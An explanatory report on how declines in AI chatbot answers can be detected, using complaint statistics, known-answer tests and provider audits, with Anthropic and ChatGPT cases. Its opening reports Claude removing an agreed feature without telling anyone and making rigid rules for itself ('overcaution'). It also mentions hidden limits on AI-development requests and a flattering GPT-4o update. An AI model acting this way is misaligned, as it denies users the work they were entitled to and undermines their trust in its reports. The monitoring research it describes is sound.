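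Arbus blamed some of the other reports on "overcaution". He explained that Claude may make rules for itself during a long task and then follow them too rigidly. Pearl describes a possible example from Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company. Kozloski said Claude had agreed to let users filter matches by race, then removed the feature without telling anyone. If his account is accurate, the result was wrong in a way the user would care about, whatever the cause.

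When these users got a bad result, Claude might have made an ordinary mistake, followed a rule of its own, or lacked a skill that Anthropic had limited in training. A second model could help find the fault but could not show which explanation was correct. Schirano also reported that Claude would admit to a mistake, but this is weak evidence for any of these explanations, since models often accept a correction whether or not it is right.

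### Who was affected and what gave the declines away

The table compares the seven changes. Anthropic published shares for only two of them, and those shares have different bases. One is a share of requests to one model in 2025, and the other is a share of all traffic to Fable 5 in 2026.

| Change | When it lasted | Share affected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Complaints, followed by an investigation |
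| Characters that did not belong | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not published | The same investigation |
| Likeliest token dropped | Late August to 4 September 2025 (12 September for Opus 3) | Not published | The same investigation, with user reports for Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Not published | Anthropic announced it and users objected |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Not published | Reproducible examples from users |
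| Limit on length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not published | A broader set of tests |
| Hidden limits on AI development | 9 June to about 11 June 2026 | Estimated at 0.03% | Anthropic's own system card |

The limits on AI development probably affected the smallest share of requests, yet Anthropic reversed them within about two days, while the misrouting lasted a month. Critics of the hidden limits could immediately quote a paragraph from the card and argue about it, but users with misrouted requests first had to persuade the company that anything had happened. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, the limits might have lasted much longer.

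In the first two incidents, many of the people affected were using Claude to write software, where the results often reveal faults. Code may fail to run, and a user can see Claude repeat a step. These users also ran into the faults while doing real work, so they had a reason to complain. By contrast, test users had rated the flattering GPT-4o update highly, which helped it pass OpenAI's checks.

Non-experts probably contributed to the complaints, but nobody has published a breakdown of who sent them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people from every major occupation managed to do what they wanted on coding tasks. The users who met the spring faults must therefore have included many who were not professional programmers. They could easily report a Thai word in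 an English answer, an assistant that forgot things or a program that no longer opened, but the audit of thousands of session files took much more technical skill.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that non-experts exposed a decline by recognising wrong facts in fields they did not know. The evidence they could supply came from how the answers looked, how the program behaved or what happened when they used the result. The June limits gave them almost no such evidence, and those limits were aimed at specialists anyway.

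The 2025 faults also affected people who got no such feedback. The status page lists Claude's ordinary chat website among the affected products, next to Claude Code. Someone who asked about a tax rule there on 31 August might have had their question misrouted and never found out. Anthropic corrected the routing partly because people whose code had gone wrong complained, and the correction helped the person asking about tax too. If the fault had affected only answers about tax, those complaints would not have been made.

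## Finding a decline by counting reports and repeating tests

A company with millions of users can look for a decline in its model's answers without relying on any one user to prove it. It can count complaints and look for a rise, or it can ask its model the same questions every week and compare the scores. Simple arithmetic shows how long each method would take, and why counting complaints can fail in the fields where users most need it to work.

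### Counting reports from a whole population

Call an answer newly wrong if the model would have got it right before the decline. It leads to a report only if a person able to judge it reads it, notices the error and bothers to report it. Let *W* be the number of newly wrong answers a day, *c* the share read by competent people, *n* the chance that such a reader notices the error, and *r* the chance that someone who notices reports it. The number of extra reports a day is:

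$$R = W \times c \times n \times r$$

Suppose a model gives 200,000 newly wrong answers a day, and competent people read 10% of them, notice 40% of the errors they read and report 0.5% of the errors they notice. That makes 40 extra reports a day.

Whether 40 is enough depends on how much complaints vary anyway. Suppose the daily number has a standard deviation of 100, meaning that it typically differs from its average by about that much. On any one day, the extra 40 would be lost in this variation. But over *D* days the extra reports add up to *RD*, while the ordinary variation in the total grows only with the square root of *D*, because high and low days partly cancel out. A common threshold for a real signal is three standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed about once in 740 tries. The extra reports reach it when:

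$$RD = 3 \times 100\sqrt{D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \left(\frac{300}{R}\right)^2$$

With 40 extra reports a day, finding the decline takes about 56 days. If there are a tenth as many experts, so that competent people read only 1% of the answers, there are four extra reports a day. Finding the decline then takes a hundred times as long, 5,625 days or about 15 years.

These figures assume that the company knows the normal level of complaints exactly and that each day is independent of the last. If it has to estimate the normal level from an equally long period before the decline, the wait doubles. A news story about chatbots or a growing number of users can also raise complaints for weeks. The same problem occurs in medicine. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, serious drug reactions reported to the American regulator rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient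 prescriptions. Nobody can tell from the counts alone how much of this rise was extra harm and how much was extra reporting.

The reporting rate of 0.5% is an illustration, but real rates can be about that low. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on about 0.6% of their exchanges with a coding assistant. Some people do not know that they can send feedback. In the survey for *Constraining Participation* (2024), this accounted for 34.6% of the reasons people gave for not sending feedback on a chatbot.

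People who have noticed a serious error may report it more often than that, though reporting rates in medicine are low. A review of 37 studies from 12 countries, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of which were reported to the national monitoring programme. Still, if chatbot users reported 6% of the errors they noticed, there would be 480 extra reports a day in the first example, enough to make the rise clear on the first day. Making errors easier to report could therefore help as much as having more experts.

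The model also assumes that non-experts contribute nothing, and the 15-year figure is very sensitive to this. Suppose the other 99% of readers have a discrimination of 0.02, so that they suspect a wrong answer slightly more often than a right one, and that they report their suspicions at the same rate. They would add about 20 reports a day, and the wait would fall from 15 years to about five months. Many very poor judges can together reveal a decline that none of them could see alone. But if the new errors were slightly more convincing than the right answers they replaced, so that discrimination was −0.02, the same readers would send about 20 fewer reports a day, and complaints would fall as the answers got worse.

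### Sorting complaints by field

A company can also sort complaints by subject before counting them. Suppose it divides them into 100 fields of equal size whose complaints vary independently. Each field's count then has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 100 for the total. The table shows how long the same 200,000 newly wrong answers a day would take to raise complaints by three standard deviations, again ignoring reports from non-experts.

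| Where the newly wrong answers are | Extra reports a day | All complaints counted together | Each field counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all fields, 10% competent readers | 40 | 56 days | 15 years |
| In one field, 10% competent readers | 40 | 56 days | Less than a day |
| In one field, 1% competent readers | 4 | 15 years | 56 days |

Sorting reports by field makes a decline easier to find when it is concentrated, because complaints about cooking and football no longer hide the ones about medicines. It makes an evenly spread decline harder to find, because each field then has less than one extra report a day. A company should count reports both in total and by field. Watching 100 fields also creates 100 chances of a false alarm, so the company would need a threshold of about 4.2 standard deviations for each field to keep the overall risk the same. The 56 days in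 the last row would then become about 110.

A company can detect a fault that affects several fields through reports from the field where readers are best at spotting errors. Suppose half of the newly wrong answers are about programming and half are about tax. About programming, 30% of readers can tell that something is wrong, often because the code crashes, but only 1% can about tax. Programmers would send 60 extra reports a day, and people asking about tax would send two. If the company counted all complaints together, it would see the rise in about 23 days, and fixing the shared fault would help both groups. If only the 100,000 tax answers had got worse, the same count would take about 62 years to reveal the rise.

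### Asking the same questions again

A known-answer test avoids most of these problems. Experts write the questions and agree on the answers once, and a computer can then grade a model as often as the company likes. If each question takes an expert half an hour, 3,800 questions take 1,900 hours, or about a year of one person's work. In the reporting example, competent people had to read 20,000 wrong answers every day.

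The number of questions depends mainly on how small a decline the test has to detect. Let *p*₁ be the model's accuracy before the decline and *p*₂ its accuracy afterwards. If each run uses a fresh sample of questions, the number needed per run is roughly:

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a decline of the stated size.

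| Fall in accuracy | Questions per run |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |

Asking the same questions both times usually requires fewer questions than using a new set for the second test. If 3% of answers change from right to wrong and 1% change from wrong to right, about 800 questions are enough to detect the resulting two-point fall in accuracy, because the other 96% add no random variation to the comparison. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly test would show a significant change two or three times a year even if the model never changed, so testers should repeat the test before acting on a surprising result.

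An average can hide a serious decline in one field. If 3,800 questions cover 50 fields equally, each field has 76. A fall from 90% to 70% in one field lowers the overall score by only 0.4 points, which the test would probably miss. Those 76 questions would be enough to detect the fall if the testers scored that field separately, but the test can't detect a decline in a field it leaves out.

Tax thresholds and treatment guidelines change, so an answer key can also become wrong while the model's answers stay right. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list in a talk on testing language models. A model that has memorised the answers can keep a high score while its answers to new questions get worse. Keeping some questions secret and regularly replacing others helps, but each replacement again requires an expert.

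Testers who use a company's developer interface may also get a different service from the one the public gets. Anthropic raised this objection to the election test. Even on the same interface, a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to its best model.

### Changes in ChatGPT in 2023

An early attempt at this kind of testing shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. Here are some of the results for GPT-4, the stronger one:

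| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered and passes its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same, after removing any text that is not code | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions from the US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The older GPT-3.5 instead improved on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%, so the updates did not make everything worse. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some every day. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts.

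The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper tested the models only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested them on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". In their view, the model had replaced one bad guess with another and was no worse at mathematics. They distinguished a model's *capability* (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its *behaviour* (what it does with a particular prompt). Companies often adjust behaviour through further training, so a change in behaviour is not evidence of lost capability.

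The results for code support them. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail when a computer ran the whole reply. When the marks were removed, more of its programs were correct than the March version's.

Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is less complete for prime numbers. Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes, and the March version scored 84% on the mixed set, where guessing "prime" every time would score 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out non-primes with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or divisible by five. The March version could apparently recognise these easy ones. It also reasoned step by step when asked to, whereas the June version did not do so and answered in about four characters on average. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June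 version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from the missing reasoning, which a different prompt might have restored.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. Someone who asks whether 17,077 is prime and is wrongly told that it is not is misled in either case. Programmers could see that their code had stopped running and look for a fix, but a person who cannot check a one-word answer has no reason to try another prompt.

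The medical exam results come closest to a silent decline. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. If none changed from one wrong answer to another, 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong, almost twice the fall in the score, and 4.0% went from wrong to right. Each newly wrong answer can harm somebody who would have got the right one in March.

### Checking whether the model has changed

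People outside a field can look for a change in an AI's answers without knowing which answers are right. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes two kinds of monitoring. One compares a system's accuracy with an earlier figure, and the other compares the pattern of its outputs with an earlier pattern. The second kind needs no answer key, but it shows only that the outputs have changed, not whether they are worse.

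Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a method for open models, which anyone can download. Many companies run these models for customers, and some save money by quantizing them, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely. The test works as follows:

1. The tester sends about 25 prompts to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting around ten replies to each prompt from both.
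2. A program compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
3. The program works out the average similarity within each set of replies and between the two sets, and combines them:

$$\text{difference} = S_{\text{copy, copy}} + S_{\text{service, service}} - 2\,S_{\text{copy, service}}$$

4. It then compares the result with what would happen if both sets came from the same model.

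Suppose that, for each of two sources, two replies from that source match at 12 positions on average, while two replies from different sources match at 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero.

In simulations that compared individual tokens, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. At the test's 1% false-alarm rate, chance would explain very few of these differences. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this connection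 and said that no company saw the results before publication.

Replies can differ without being worse. On programming questions, services whose replies differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the link was only moderate. Some services with very different replies were about equally bad at the task.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a dishonest provider could escape such tests. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Model Equality Testing did better on large models, but when a provider used the quantized version for only 20% of requests, the test caught the change no more often than it raised false alarms. Benchmarks often missed quantization too. On a broad test of knowledge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized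 version 77.8%. A substitution that barely changes the score may do most users little harm.

Cai and colleagues thought the most robust solution was secure hardware that certifies which model is running. In their trial with many simultaneous requests, it reduced the amount of text generated per second by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it, and the certificate doesn't show whether the model's answers are good.

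### The newest audits

Checking for changes has since become cheap enough to do every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services and recorded the probabilities they gave for the next token. A change in the model usually shifts these probabilities. In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year. An earlier project, DailyBench, gave five models a set of benchmark questions four times a day, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

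Most services do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two tokens. A tiny change in the model can make one of the two stop appearing. Over 23 days, eight of 53 services showed a lasting change. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, recording that on 29 January the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

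A method this sensitive could raise an alarm after every harmless software update. It is most useful for deciding when to run a known-answer test, which can show whether the answers have got worse. The expensive test would then run only when something had changed.

Resellers can make much larger changes. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official versions are unavailable. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model connections at three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% right, while the versions from the three services got about 37%.

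By the formula above, roughly 15 medical questions would be enough to detect a fall that large. An ordinary user who asks one medical question a month and cannot grade the reply could still miss it. Readers cannot tell from the figures whether the 187 papers contain wrong results. A reseller that passes a test could also change its model the next day.

Testers also have to avoid accusing honest providers, who can legitimately run the same model with settings that make its replies more or less varied. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that adjusts for such differences, then counts the replies that would still be very surprising from the advertised model. On 26 services that appeared honest, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting, with 200 requests, that a provider had replaced the model in 10% of replies. TokenRhythm,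 the company that developed the test, also adjusted Model Equality Testing to allow for the same honest variation, but the adjusted version detected none of these partial replacements. *API-TAIL* failed completely in one setting, where the replacement was the previous version of the same model, run by its own developer, a substitution that users would also struggle to notice.

*AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses to use, because the wording of replies is becoming a less reliable way to identify the model behind an AI agent. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute model.

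A reseller can also provide the right model but run it with less reasoning effort. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, call reasoning effort a credence good, since customers cannot observe how much reasoning they receive or whether it made a difference. Their audit sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer paid for and once at a lower level, and a computer grades both answers. If the reseller secretly uses low effort for both, each answer is equally likely to be better. The answer requested at the higher level would then have less than a 1% chance of winning seven times in a row, not counting ties.

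The auditor keeps score with imaginary bets, starting with $1 and always betting part of the money on the paid answer. If the reseller is cheating, these bets are fair, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every puzzle and stop once it reaches $20, without raising the risk of a false result above 5%. A company that checks its complaints every day could use the same idea to limit false alarms.

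Six of the seven resellers that Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested failed on at least one model. Some had reduced the reasoning effort, while others had raised it when the customer asked for less, which can increase the bill. Failing to earn a certificate is weaker evidence than being caught cheating, because extra reasoning makes little difference to some models on these puzzles. Only 20 of the 27 models in the main trial could earn one.

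### From detection to correction

A detected decline can still last for months. Correcting it usually requires finding the cause, which outsiders can rarely do. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of the two that replied, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers had good evidence that the services had changed, but could not tell whether the cause was a new model, new software or different chips.

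Testers can narrow down the cause of a decline by putting the same questions to several versions of a service. If answers get worse in the app but not through the developer interface, the cause is probably the app's instructions, search tools or filters. If both get worse while a stored older version scores the same as before, the new model is a more likely cause. If the older version's score also falls, the testers should check their own questions and software. These comparisons need access to older versions, which OpenAI kept for only a few months when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their reply.

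Customers can switch to a rival product before anyone finds the cause of a decline. Several companies may offer the same open model, so a customer can leave a company that fails an audit without changing models. Leaving a model that only one company offers is harder, because the customer has to move to a model that behaves differently. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes how people come to rely on a model's behavior and build software around it.

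Competition rewards better answers only if customers can see which answers are better. Competition alone did not improve treatment in the laboratory market for credence goods, which are goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying them. Without published test results, a chatbot company could gain more customers by being cheaper, faster or friendlier than by being right about tax. An independent score for each field would let people who cannot judge the answers choose by quality. It would also give a company a reason to fix a decline that its customers had not noticed.

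Companies could also be required to announce changes to their models. During the 2023 argument over whether GPT-4 had got worse, Willison (2023) doubted that it had and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He suggested that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". A dated notice makes a decline easier to find because testers know which weeks to compare. Users would also know when to recheck advice they rely on.

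Requiring a company to announce changes would not reveal faults it does not know about, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025. To find those, the company would have to test the service its customers use and publish the results by field, even when it had not changed anything. An outside body could write the questions and keep them secret so that the company could not train its model on them. That body would also need to send the questions through ordinary accounts, because otherwise the company could give it better answers than other users get.
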